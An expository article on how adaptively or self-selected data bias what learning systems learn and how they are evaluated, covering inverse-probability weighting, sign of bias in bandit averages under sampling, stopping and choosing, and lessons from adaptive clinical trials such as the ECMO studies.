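# How self-selected training data biases what an AI system learns and how it is evaluated

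## What it means for a learning system to choose its own data

Most machine learning fits a model to examples that somebody has already collected, then applies the model to new cases. In the textbook *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2026) traces the standard guarantees about such a model to the assumption that the examples are drawn independently from a single fixed distribution and that the new cases come from the same distribution. Statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

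A learning system chooses its own data when its earlier results affect which examples, tasks, questions or tests come next. This is often justified because labels cost money, patients should not keep receiving the worse drug, and random testing mostly covers cases that a system handles easily. However, the data are then no longer a fair sample of the situations the system will encounter.

Statisticians knew the problem long before anyone trained a neural network. Seldin quotes Thompson, who argued in 1933 for letting even meagre early data guide later treatments, and Robbins, who in 1952 foresaw experiments whose size and composition are "functions of the observations themselves". Survey researchers worried about samples that their own designs had distorted, or that people had distorted by deciding whether to take part. Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules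 for Learning with Self-Selected Data*, add the learning algorithm as a further source of distortion. It now turns up in quite different places:

- In active learning, the model picks the examples that someone will label. A radiologist might label only the scans about which the model is least certain.
- In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options (called arms, after slot machines) and sees only the result of the one it picked. A clinic that gives a patient one treatment never observes how the same patient would have done on another.
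- In self-training, a model predicts labels for unlabelled examples, adds its most confident predictions to the training set and refits itself to the result.
- Some language models write their own training tasks. In Absolute Zero, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as the clearest case, one model both proposes tasks and solves them, while *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) starts from two untrained models, one writing programs and the other learning to predict their output.
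- Some systems choose what to ask people. An assistant may show a person two draft answers and ask which is better, having picked the pair in light of the preferences it has already inferred.
- In automated testing, an AI may pick the tests. One model looks for inputs on which another fails, and looks harder wherever it has found failures before.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Suppose that 90% of the tasks users bring to a system are easy and that it fails on 1% of those. The other 10% are hard, and it fails on 20% of them. This 90/10 mix is the target distribution, the mix of situations about which someone wants a conclusion. The true failure rate is

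$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%.$$

A learning system can also influence which tests it is given. The selection rule is the procedure that decides which item comes next. An item's selection probability, called its propensity in statistics, is the chance that the rule picks it at a given step. If a rule designed to find weaknesses made half of the tests hard, the logged failure rate would be 10.5%. A rule that mostly selects tasks the system can already do might make only 1% of the tests hard, and the logged rate would be about 1.2%. Both rates would be counted correctly, and running more tests would not remove the difference, because the averages would only get closer to 10.5% and 1.2%.

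An estimate's statistical bias is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true value. Here the bias is 7.6 percentage points upwards under one rule and 1.7 points downwards under the other.

The repair is to count each result in proportion to how under-represented its kind is. Easy tasks make up 90% of real use but 50% of the tests in the weakness-hunting case, so each easy result gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each hard result gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted failure rate is

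$$0.5 \times 1.8 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 20\% = 2.9\%.$$

This is inverse-probability weighting, and its general form comes from a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson on survey sampling. Take a population of $N$ items with values $y_i$, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability that item $i$ ends up in the sample $S$. Their estimate of the population mean, in the form that *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (2020) gives, is

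$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Item $i$ enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and contributes $y_i/\pi_i$ when it does. Its average contribution is therefore $\pi_i \times y_i/\pi_i = y_i$, the same as in a complete count. Suppose the population has 9,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, and 500 of each are tested. An easy task has a 1 in 18 chance of selection and a hard one has a 1 in 2 chance, so each tested easy task stands for 18 tasks and each tested hard task for 2. The expected 5 easy failures and 100 hard failures then stand for 90 and 200 failures, a total of 290 in 10,000 tasks.

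The table also gives standard errors, which measure how much an estimate typically differs from its own average by chance. They are calculated for 1,000 tests, with the numbers of easy and hard tests fixed in advance in the second and third rows.

| Share of hard tests | Raw failure rate | Weights (easy, hard) | Weighted failure rate | Standard error of the weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random sample) | 2.9% | 1, 1 | 2.9% | 0.5 points |
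| 50% | 10.5% | 1.8, 0.2 | 2.9% | 0.4 points |
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.91, 10 | 2.9% | 1.3 points |

Once the weights are in place, testing half hard tasks gives a slightly more precise estimate than a random sample of the same size, so choosing the tests is not harmful in itself. The estimate is more precise because most real failures happen on hard tasks or on a few easy ones that the 500 easy tests still cover. The problem is in the last row, where only ten hard tasks represent the whole hard category, so one more or one fewer failure among them changes the estimate by a percentage point. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) describes this as a well-known weakness of the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, whose variance can be large when selection probabilities are small.

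If the rule never picks a hard task, the weight would be 0.1/0, which is undefined, so reweighting cannot correct the bias. *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) therefore states the Horvitz-Thompson result for populations in which every individual has a nonzero chance of selection. This condition is called positivity, and it must hold for every item that matters. *Positivity* (2022) distinguishes a structural zero, which makes the quantity impossible to identify from the data, from a probability near zero, which still allows identification but makes estimates unstable. For example, doctors do not knowingly give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it, so hospital records cannot show how those patients would fare on it, however many records there are.

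Weighting by category, as in the example, works only if the tested tasks in each category are representative of that category. If the rule selects the most difficult of the hard tasks, and the system fails on 40% of those, the weighted estimate is 4.9% instead of 2.9%. Correct weights require the selection probability of each task, which a coarse label such as "hard" does not provide.

### What is lost without independent draws

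If a model is fixed before anyone draws the sample, the $n$ draws are independent, and errors are scored between 0 and 1, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 1,000 draws, the chance of understating the error rate by five percentage points or more is below 0.7%.

Self-selection undermines this in two ways. It changes the mix of cases, so the average may settle on the wrong number. It also makes the cases depend on one another, and Seldin notes that an average of dependent data may converge more slowly than the theorems imply, or not at all. For example, a tester that runs one task and then 999 light rewordings of it has 1,000 results but hardly more information than one result would give.

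Two different errors are often called bias. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) separates statistical bias, which comes from how the examples were selected and arises whatever the model is, from overfitting bias, which comes from judging a model on the data it was fitted to. Seldin illustrates overfitting with a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. On its own training set, each example's closest match is itself, so the measured error is zero, while the error on new cases usually is not. Testing on held-out data selected by the same lopsided rule would remove only the overfitting bias, while weighting the training data removes only the statistical bias.

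### The sample as a function of the model

The selection rule in the task example was fixed, but in a learning system it changes, because each round of data changes the model and the model changes the next round of data. In *Reciprocal Learning*, Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer (2024) showed that active learning, bandits and self-training can all be described by a single framework of this kind. Rodemann and Bailie later asked how well such a model performs on data outside its own sample.

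Their definition runs as follows. Let $P$ be the target distribution, $\hat P_t$ the training sample at round $t$, and $\theta_t$ the model at that round. The starting sample $\hat P_0$ consists of independent draws from $P$, and $\theta_0$ is the model with the lowest average loss on it, a loss being a number for how bad a prediction is. Each later round has two steps:

$$\hat P_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, \hat P_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} R(\hat P_{t+1}, \theta).$$

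The function $f$ takes the current model and sample and returns the next sample. The model is then refitted using $R(\hat P, \theta)$, the average loss of model $\theta$ on sample $\hat P$. Only $\hat P_0$ is a random sample from the target distribution. Every later sample depends on the earlier models, and Rodemann and Bailie can bound how far the sample drifts only by placing conditions on $f$.

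Here, $f$ covers both selecting inputs and labeling them. In active learning, the model influences only the selection, because the labels come from an outside source, such as a human expert. In self-training, the model also supplies the labels. This difference affects what can be corrected, because weighting the examples can undo a skewed selection of inputs but cannot fix a wrong label. Models that write their own tasks may get their labels from outside or supply them themselves. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), Absolute Zero checks solutions by running code, whereas a related system, Agent0, trains its solver on the majority vote of its own answers.

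Selection may be deterministic or random. Suppose a rule scores two candidate examples 2 and 0. A deterministic rule always takes the higher score, so the other example has a selection probability of zero and positivity fails. Rodemann and colleagues also describe a random version, which draws each example with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The two examples then have selection probabilities of 88% and 12%, so positivity holds. Farquhar and colleagues suggest another simple fix, which is to ignore the scores with a small probability and pick uniformly at random. If that happens in 10% of draws from a pool of 1,000 examples, every example keeps a selection probability of at least 1 in 10,000. This satisfies positivity, but the weights can be very large.

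Unlike a volunteer deciding whether to answer a survey, an algorithm can record the probabilities it used to select its data. In *Towards Bayesian Data Selection*, Rodemann (2024) proposes deriving these probabilities from the criterion a self-training algorithm uses to pick examples, then weighting the examples by the inverse of their probabilities. He also warns that such weighting tends to inflate variance.

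### Changing the sample and changing the population

$P$ has no subscript $t$ because the system changes what it sees, while the world it is learning about stays the same. In performative prediction, the world changes too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be empty and so draws drivers onto it. A video service that predicts a viewer will like a clip, and so displays it prominently, makes a click more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a pupil's success.

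The formal device is a distribution map $D(\theta)$, the distribution of cases that results from deploying model $\theta$. If $\phi$ is the model now in use, the loss that a new model $\theta$ will meet after deployment splits into two parts:

$$R(D(\theta), \theta) = R(D(\phi), \theta) + \big[R(D(\theta), \theta) - R(D(\phi), \theta)\big].$$

The first term is the loss under present conditions, and lowering it is ordinary learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the second way of reducing loss "steering", in which the model does better because its deployment has shifted the cases towards ones it handles well.

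In the task example, suppose that users notice the system's failures and start bringing it easy tasks in place of half of their hard ones. Hard tasks fall from 10% to 5% of the total and the failure rate drops to 1.95%, although the system has not improved at anything. The new rate is accurate and correctly weights the new mix of tasks. When the system instead selects its own data, the true rate stays at 2.9%, but it may not be recoverable from the distorted record. A system can both select its data and change the population that the data comes from. A recommendation service, for example, decides which videos it collects clicks on, and over time it may also change what people like to watch.

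### Three questions to keep apart

When a learning system chooses its own data, we can ask whether the learned model does well on the target distribution, whether estimates such as a reported failure rate or preference are correct on average, and whether the stated uncertainty is accurate. A 95% confidence interval, for example, should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The share of repetitions in which it actually does is called its coverage.

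A good result on one of these questions does not guarantee a good result on the others. If half the tasks a system practised on were hard, it may well have become better at real work, but its failure rate in the log will still be higher than its failure rate in that work. Conversely, Farquhar and colleagues found that weights that correct the estimate of a model's error can make a neural network worse when used to train it.

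The reported uncertainty can be wrong whether or not the estimate is. Under the earlier rule that makes 1% of tasks hard, the raw failure rate in 1,000 tests is 1.2%. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.9%, which excludes the true rate of 2.9%. Weighting the results brings the estimate to 2.9% on average. But an analyst who then computes the margin of error as though the 1,000 results were a random sample would report about one percentage point either way, when the correct margin is about two and a half.

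## Why averages of adaptively collected data are biased, and in which direction

Weighting by category corrects a skewed mix of easy and hard tasks, provided that the tasks tested in each category are a fair sample of it. But if the number of tasks drawn from a category depends on how the earlier ones turned out, a plain average of that category's failures can be biased even though every draw was fair.

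Statisticians usually study this in a bandit problem, where an option might be a treatment, a version of a web page or a category of test tasks. Each draw from an option is an independent result with the same unknown true mean. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, distinguish three points at which results can affect the average. Results determine which option to draw from next in adaptive sampling, when to stop collecting data in adaptive stopping, and which option's average to report in adaptive choosing. A rule that favours high results biases the average downwards if it governs sampling, and upwards if it governs stopping or choosing.

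### Sampling that favours promising options

A rule that gives more draws to whichever option is doing well biases the options' averages downward. An option with a lucky start receives many more draws, which bring its average back towards the true mean. An option with an unlucky start receives few, so its average stays too low. Over many repetitions, the overestimates no longer cancel the underestimates, because later data mostly correct the overestimates.

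Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. An experimenter flips each of two coins once and gives the third flip to the coin with the better result, or to coin 1 if they tie. Heads count as 1 and tails as 0. If both coins are fair, four cases are equally likely:

| First flips (coin 1, coin 2) | Third flip | Flips of coin 1 | Expected average of coin 1 |
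|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | Coin 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Heads, tails | Coin 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Tails, tails | Coin 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Tails, heads | Coin 2 | 1 | 0 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, so the average of coin 1 has a bias of −0.0625. The bias comes entirely from the last row. If coin 1 were flipped a second time there, its expected average in that row would be 0.25 and the overall mean would be exactly 0.5. Coin 2 has the same bias, even though every tie goes to coin 1.

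The same reasoning works for coins that are not fair. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be their chances of heads. Coin 1 misses its second flip with probability $(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$, and whenever that happens its average stays at 0 instead of rising to $\mu_1/2$ in expectation. The bias is therefore

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2,$$

which is negative unless one of the coins always lands the same way.

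Nie and colleagues then prove a general theorem for selection rules that meet two conditions:

- "Exploit" compares two histories that are identical except for the results of one option, which has had the same number of draws in both. If the rule picks that option when its average is lower, it must also pick it when its average is higher.
- "Independence of Irrelevant Options" applies when the rule passes over an option. The results of that option must then have no influence on which of the others the rule picks.

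Under these conditions, after any fixed number of rounds $T$, the average $\hat\mu_k(T)$ of every option $k$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k(T)] \le \mu_k.$$

The two sides are equal only if the number of draws from the option does not depend on its own results. The second condition makes it possible to analyze one option alone in the proof, with the other options' results held fixed. This condition is unnecessary when there are only two options.

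Both conditions are fairly easy to meet. A greedy rule, which always draws from the option with the highest average so far, meets them, and a greedy rule that occasionally picks at random does too. Upper-confidence-bound rules also meet them. These rules add to each option's average an allowance that shrinks as the option receives more draws, which "Exploit" permits because it only compares histories with equal numbers of draws. Under some assumptions about the distributions, Nie and colleagues extend the result to Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best given the data.

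In their simulations, the bias was sometimes as large as the difference the experiment was supposed to detect. With two options whose true means were 1 and 0.75, and results with a standard deviation of 1, greedy sampling produced a bias of −0.32 after 16 draws. In another simulation with five options, at least three of the five averages were below their true means in 66% of runs after 100 rounds of greedy sampling, where fixed sample sizes would give 50%.

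### The covariance formula

Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, derived an exact expression for this bias. They were studying trials that send more patients to the treatment that seems to be working. Let $n$ be the number of draws from an option and $\hat\mu$ their average, so that $n\hat\mu$ is their total. Whatever earlier results led the rule to make a draw, the draw adds $\mu$ to the total on average. Hence

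$$\mathbb{E}[n\hat\mu] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[n].$$

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, n) = \mathbb{E}[n\hat\mu] - \mathbb{E}[n]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] = \mathbb{E}[n]\,\big(\mu - \mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]\big).$$

Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[n]$ and changing the sign gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, n)}{\mathbb{E}[n]}.$$

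The bias has the opposite sign to the covariance, so it is negative when high averages tend to go with large samples and positive when they tend to go with small ones.

In the example with two fair coins, coin 1 gets two flips in three of the four cases and one flip in the fourth, so $\mathbb{E}[n] = 1.75$. Its expected number of heads is $(1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.875$. The covariance is then $0.875 - 1.75 \times 0.4375 = 0.109375$, and the bias is $-0.109375/1.75 = -0.0625$, as before.

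The first line of the derivation also has a practical use. If 1,000 people ran the coin experiment and somebody pooled all their flips of coin 1, the share of heads would be close to 0.875/1.75 = 0.5, the correct value. The mean of their 1,000 separate averages would be close to 0.4375, because it gives a run with one flip the same weight as a run with two. But pooling only helps people who can repeat the whole experiment, and most have a single run.

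Bowden and Trippa tried the formula on a "play-the-winner" trial with 25 patients and two treatments. Each patient's treatment is decided by drawing a random ball from an imaginary urn, which starts with one ball for each treatment. A success adds a ball for the same treatment, and a failure adds one for the other. They simulated 50,000 trials for each of six pairs of success rates, and the bias was always negative. It was larger for the weaker treatment and grew with the gap between the two success rates, but it was generally small.

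Most trials aim to estimate the difference between treatments, and subtracting one underestimate from another cancels part of the error. The remaining error tends to favor the better treatment, because the weaker one is underestimated more. In *A burn-in(g) question*, Tang, Baas and colleagues (2026) calculated the bias exactly for two-arm trials and found that the estimated difference was mostly too large. Starting with a period of equal allocation reduced the bias. In a 240-patient design that first assigned 63 patients to each arm, the largest bias across the true differences they considered was about half a percentage point.

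### When more draws do not help

The bias usually shrinks as results accumulate, but it can persist under a greedy rule, which may drop a good option after a few poor results and never sample it again. Nie and colleagues still found a bias of −0.2 after 1,000 greedy draws from their two options. Under an upper-confidence-bound rule, the bias of the best option soon approached zero, because the allowance for uncertainty ensured that the option kept being sampled.

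A large expected number of draws does not guarantee an accurate average either. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) show this in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* with a deliberately extreme rule. The rule draws once from option 1, whose results follow a standard normal distribution. If this first result is among the 5% furthest from the true mean, the rule never draws from option 1 again. Otherwise it draws only from option 1. The expected number of draws from option 1 grows without limit, yet in one run out of twenty its average stays at least 1.96 standard deviations from the true mean forever.

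Their bounds on the error therefore use an "effective sample size", $1/\mathbb{E}[1/n]$, which gives more weight to runs with very few draws than the expected sample size does. In the extreme example, it never exceeds 20, however long the experiment lasts. The reported option's average does converge to the true mean if the number of draws from that option grows without limit in essentially every run.

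### Stopping at a good moment

Bowden and Trippa's covariance formula assumed that the total number of patients was fixed in advance. Shin and colleagues extended it to experiments that stop in response to results, as long as the expected number of draws is finite. If an experimenter stops as soon as the results look high, high averages are associated with small samples, so the covariance between the average and the sample size is negative and the bias is positive.

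Stopping at the first success is the simplest case. If each draw succeeds with probability $m$, the first success comes at draw $n$ with probability $(1-m)^{n-1}m$, and the average at that moment is $1/n$. Its expected value is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,(1-m)^{n-1}\,m = \frac{m\ln(1/m)}{1-m},$$

which exceeds $m$ for every $m$ between 0 and 1.

Now suppose the "success" being counted is a failure of the system under test, and the true failure rate is 1%. Somebody who tests until the first failure, then divides one by the number of tests, will report about 4.7% on average. One run in a hundred fails on the first test and gives a failure rate of 100%, and these runs alone contribute one percentage point to the 4.7%. The covariance formula gives the same result. A run takes 100 tests on average and always contains exactly one failure, so the covariance is $1 - 100 \times 0.0465 = -3.65$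 and the bias is $3.65/100$, or +3.65 percentage points. For a true rate of 0.1%, the average report is 0.69%, about seven times the true rate.

Cox recognised in 1952 that the option to stop early biases the estimate, according to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*. Shin and colleagues call a stopping rule optimistic if raising any one result can never delay stopping. A rule that stops when an average first crosses some upper limit is optimistic, whatever the shape of the limit.

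They also simulated an experimenter who draws alternately from two options and stops when the first option's average leads by a large enough margin, or after 200 draws. The first option's average came out too high and the second's too low, both when the options were equal and when the first was better. The bias was larger when the first was better, because those runs ended after fewer draws.

### Reporting the best result

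Picking the option with the highest average biases that average upward, even if every option has the same fixed number of draws. If ten equally good options have averages with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest will typically exceed the true mean by about 1.5 standard errors. For instance, if ten versions of a model each succeed on half of all tasks, and a developer tests each on 100 tasks, the standard error is five percentage points. The best-looking version will typically show a success rate of nearly 58%. The bias grows slowly with the number of options, reaching about 2.5 standard errors for a hundred.

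Every option's average can be biased downward while the highest average is biased upward, as the two fair coins show. Suppose the experimenter follows the same three-flip rule and then reports whichever coin has the higher average. The expected higher average in the four cases of the table is 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.75, which gives a mean of 0.6875. Each coin's average has a bias of −0.0625, but the reported average has a bias of +0.1875, because the experimenter reports a coin mostly in the runs where it was lucky.

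In their paper on risk and consistency, Shin and colleagues add a fourth source of bias, which they call rewinding: an analyst looks back over the experiment and reports an average from an earlier moment. Someone who flips a fair coin twice and reports the higher of the two running averages will get 1, 1, 0.5 or 0 with equal probability. The mean is 0.625 rather than 0.5, even though the number of flips was fixed and there was only one coin.

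### Combining the three

Since these effects point in different directions, the direction of the overall bias in an experiment depends on what the experimenter did with the results. Shin and colleagues therefore criticise the title of the paper by Nie and colleagues as "unfortunately misleading for practitioners". The paper's theorem holds for an option and a time that are both fixed in advance. A practitioner who looks up the options that a bandit algorithm favoured might conclude from the title that their averages are cautious estimates, when they may well be too high.

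The criticism of the title is fair, but it doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers each option at each fixed time. Nie and colleagues themselves contrast their result with picking winners. They note that reporting the highest of ten random draws gives a positive bias, and that the best-looking option differs from run to run.

Shin and colleagues use a single quantity to determine the sign of the bias in combined cases. For a given option, the quantity is $1/n$ if the experimenter reports that option after drawing from it $n$ times, and 0 if the experimenter reports another one. If raising any one of the option's results can never lower this quantity, the option's average cannot be biased downwards in the runs that report it. If raising a result can never increase the quantity, the average cannot be biased upwards in those runs. The three separate signs follow from the same condition, because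 extra draws reduce $1/n$, stopping earlier increases it, and being the reported option raises the quantity from zero.

One of their applications is lil'UCB, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm for finding the best of several options. It stops once one option's draws reach a set multiple of all the others' combined, and reports that option. Separately, its sampling should push the average down, and its stopping and choosing should push it up. Raising one of an option's results makes the algorithm more likely to report that option, and lets the option reach the stopping point with fewer draws. The quantity therefore never falls, so the reported average is always biased upwards.

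Simulations with three options confirmed this for gaps of 1, 3 and 5 standard deviations between neighbouring means. The bias was larger for larger gaps, because the experiment ends sooner when the choice is easier. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for other algorithms that search for the best option.

### A tester and a developer

These signs also hold when testing an AI system if the tester is searching for failures and so favours high failure rates. They all reverse if a developer favours low failure rates, hoping to show that the system is reliable. In the table, "too low" and "too high" mean that the measured failure rate, averaged over many repetitions, is below or above the true rate. Each row assumes that results influence only the decision in that row, and that the tasks within a category are random draws from it.

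| What the results decide | Tester who searches for failures | Developer who hopes for passes |
|---|---|---|
| Which category to test next | Returns to categories that have failed: each category's rate is too low | Returns to categories that have passed: each category's rate is too high |
| When to stop | Stops at a failure: too high | Stops after a clean run: too low |
| Which category to report | Reports the worst: too high | Reports the best: too low |

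The first row concerns the failure rate within each category, so its downward error applies to the tester even though the tester's log will be full of failures. Weighting the categories by their share of real use corrects for the surplus of difficult tasks in the log but not for this smaller error, so a tester who weights correctly may still slightly underestimate the true failure rate.

A tester who lets results decide all three things, as lil'UCB does, will overestimate the failure rate of the category the search ends on. For other combinations, the table alone does not show whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

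Suppose a developer tests a system whose true failure rate is 5%, starting with 20 random tasks. If all 20 pass, the developer stops and reports a failure rate of zero. Otherwise, the developer tests another 20 and reports the rate over all 40. The first 20 tasks all pass in 36% of runs, and the average reported rate over all runs is 4.1%. This is nearly a percentage point too low, even though the developer hasn't hidden any results or picked easy tasks.

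Someone reading a single report can see whether the developer stopped early, so the average over all runs is not much use to them. Reports from clean runs give 0% when the truth is 5%. Reports from the remaining runs err in the opposite direction, giving 6.4% on average, which is too high. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2020), in *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits*, found the same reversal in a range of sequential experiments. For example, when a test can end in favour of either of two options, the measured difference is exaggerated in favour of whichever option wins.

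Suppose a company tests prototypes of an online service and keeps those whose average revenue crosses some threshold before a deadline. Over all runs, each prototype's average is too high, but among the discarded prototypes the averages are too low. A manager who knows only about the overall bias might wrongly assume that the discarded prototypes are even worse than they looked. Similarly, stopping a test at a failure inflates failure rates overall, but the measured rate is too low for a system that reached the end of its test budget without triggering the stop. A tester who knows only about the inflation might lower that rate further, which would make the estimate worse.

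## What adaptive clinical trials show about changing a study as results arrive

Medical researchers have long used results to change studies that are still running, mainly in two ways. Response-adaptive randomization gives later patients a higher chance of receiving whichever treatment is doing better so far. In an interim analysis, statisticians look at the data before the trial's planned end, and the investigators may stop early if one treatment is clearly ahead. Robertson and colleagues note in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) that response-adaptive randomization belongs to the same broad class of methods as bandit algorithms.

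### The ECMO trial

The best-known example is the trial that Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues reported in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985). They tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which pumps blood through an artificial lung outside the body, on newborns with failing lungs, whose chance of dying they put at 80% or more. The doctors felt obliged to run a randomized trial but did not want to withhold a treatment that might save lives from half the infants, so they used the play-the-winner urn that Bowden and Trippa later simulated. The urn started with one ball for each treatment, and after each outcome they added a ball for the treatment that the outcome favoured.

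The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died, which made the odds three to one in favour of ECMO for the third. Every later infant received ECMO and survived, so the final allocation was eleven to one. The urn assigned nine of the eleven to ECMO, and the doctors gave it to the last two after the trial had met its stopping rule.

The trial's design could easily produce such a lopsided result. Suppose that ECMO always works and conventional treatment never does. Every outcome then adds an ECMO ball, and the $k$-th infant has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of receiving conventional treatment. Of ten infants, about two would receive conventional treatment on average, and there is a 36% chance that one or none would. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls.

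They also wrote that the study proved ECMO's benefit, but many doctors were not convinced. Ware (1989) recounts their objections in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*. The one infant on conventional treatment was the sickest in the study, and another hospital had just reported that all 15 of its patients survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

There was even dispute about the p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable to ECMO if the treatments were equally good. *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* (Proschan and Evans, 2020) cites two values that the statistician Wei calculated for the trial, 0.051 and 0.62. Both calculations assume that the urn assigned all twelve infants and that the same eleven would have survived on either treatment.

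- The smaller value is the chance that the urn would give ECMO to all eleven survivors.
- The larger value takes it as given that exactly one infant received conventional treatment, and is the chance that this infant was the one who died. With ordinary randomization it would be 1 in 12. The urn raises it to 62%, because a death on conventional treatment steers later infants to ECMO, while a survival would have steered more of them to conventional treatment.

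Most standard tests treat the number of patients in each group as fixed, as the second calculation does. Proschan and Evans object that this ignores evidence, since so many infants received ECMO because earlier infants had done well on it.

In a second trial, Ware and his colleagues in Boston randomized infants equally between the two treatments until four had died on one, then gave everyone the other. At their two hospitals, 11 of 13 comparable infants had died on conventional treatment in 1982 and 1983. In the trial, 6 of 10 infants survived on conventional treatment and 9 of 9 on ECMO. The next 20 infants all received ECMO, and 19 survived. Compared with the old records, any treatment with 60% survival would have looked like a large improvement, even though conventional treatment did that well in the trial.

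A conventional British trial with 185 infants later settled whether ECMO improves survival. Survival was 68% with ECMO and 41% without it, according to Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)*. The Michigan doctors had picked the right treatment, but a comparison with a single infant could not show how much better it was.

### Repeated looks and how to allow for them

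A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of trials of a useless treatment if the researchers test only once. If they test five times, after each fifth of the patients, and stop at the first significant result, the rate is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% that five independent tests would give, because each test reuses the data from the ones before. With ten tests the rate rises to nearly 20%, as Klim McPherson calculated in a 1974 article that the James Lind Library describes in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

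The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of ever crossing the line is 5% in total. McPherson found that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks achieves this. Statisticians call such a set of thresholds a group-sequential boundary. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists several for five looks, including these:

| Boundary | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
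|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Pocock's boundary makes early stopping fairly easy, but a trial that runs to the end must then reach 0.0158 instead of 0.05. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is nearly impossible to cross at the first look and close to the usual 5% at the last. It comes from a simple formula. Let $Z_k$ be the measured difference at look $k$ divided by its standard error. The trial stops if

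$$|Z_k| \ge 2.04\sqrt{5/k},$$

which is 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the fifth, where a single test would require 1.96. To keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, the planned maximum number of patients has to rise by only about 3%.

*Group sequential design theory and notation in brief* describes this as spending the permitted error, with each look using up part of the 5%. The thresholds above hold for five equally spaced looks planned in advance. An investigator who adds a sixth look because the fifth was nearly significant has already used up the whole 5%. Confidence sequences, intervals designed for continuous monitoring, allow a look after every observation, but the intervals are wider.

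### Trials that stop early for benefit

A boundary controls how often a useless treatment passes, but the estimated effect of a treatment that passes early is still too large on average. In a trial with the O'Brien–Fleming boundary and a 90% chance of detecting the true effect, the expected value of $Z_2$ at the second look is about 2.1 and the threshold is 3.23. The trial can therefore stop there only if the measured effect is more than one and a half times the true effect.

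Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) looked for this exaggeration in published research in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*. They compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, covering 63 medical questions. Reviewers who could not see the results judged whether the trials matched. The team calculated each trial's relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. The relative risks in the stopped trials were on average 0.71 times those in the matching trials (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). At that ratio, a treatment that cut risk by 20% in the ordinary trials would appear to cut it by 43% in a stopped one.

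The gap was largest in stopped trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. After adjusting for the number of events, the team found that using a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the gap. For 39 of the 63 questions, the ordinary trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

Four groups of statisticians and cancer researchers replied in letters to the journal, under the heading *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor called the comparison a logical error, because a trial's results determine which group it falls into. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that splitting an unbiased set of trials by their results is bound to produce groups that differ. In their view, the stopped trials belong in any average of the evidence, and leaving them out would itself create bias. Ellenberg, DeMets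 and Fleming accepted that stopped trials tend to overestimate benefits, but they considered the error modest and correctable. They did not think it justified continuing to randomize patients when one treatment clearly saves lives.

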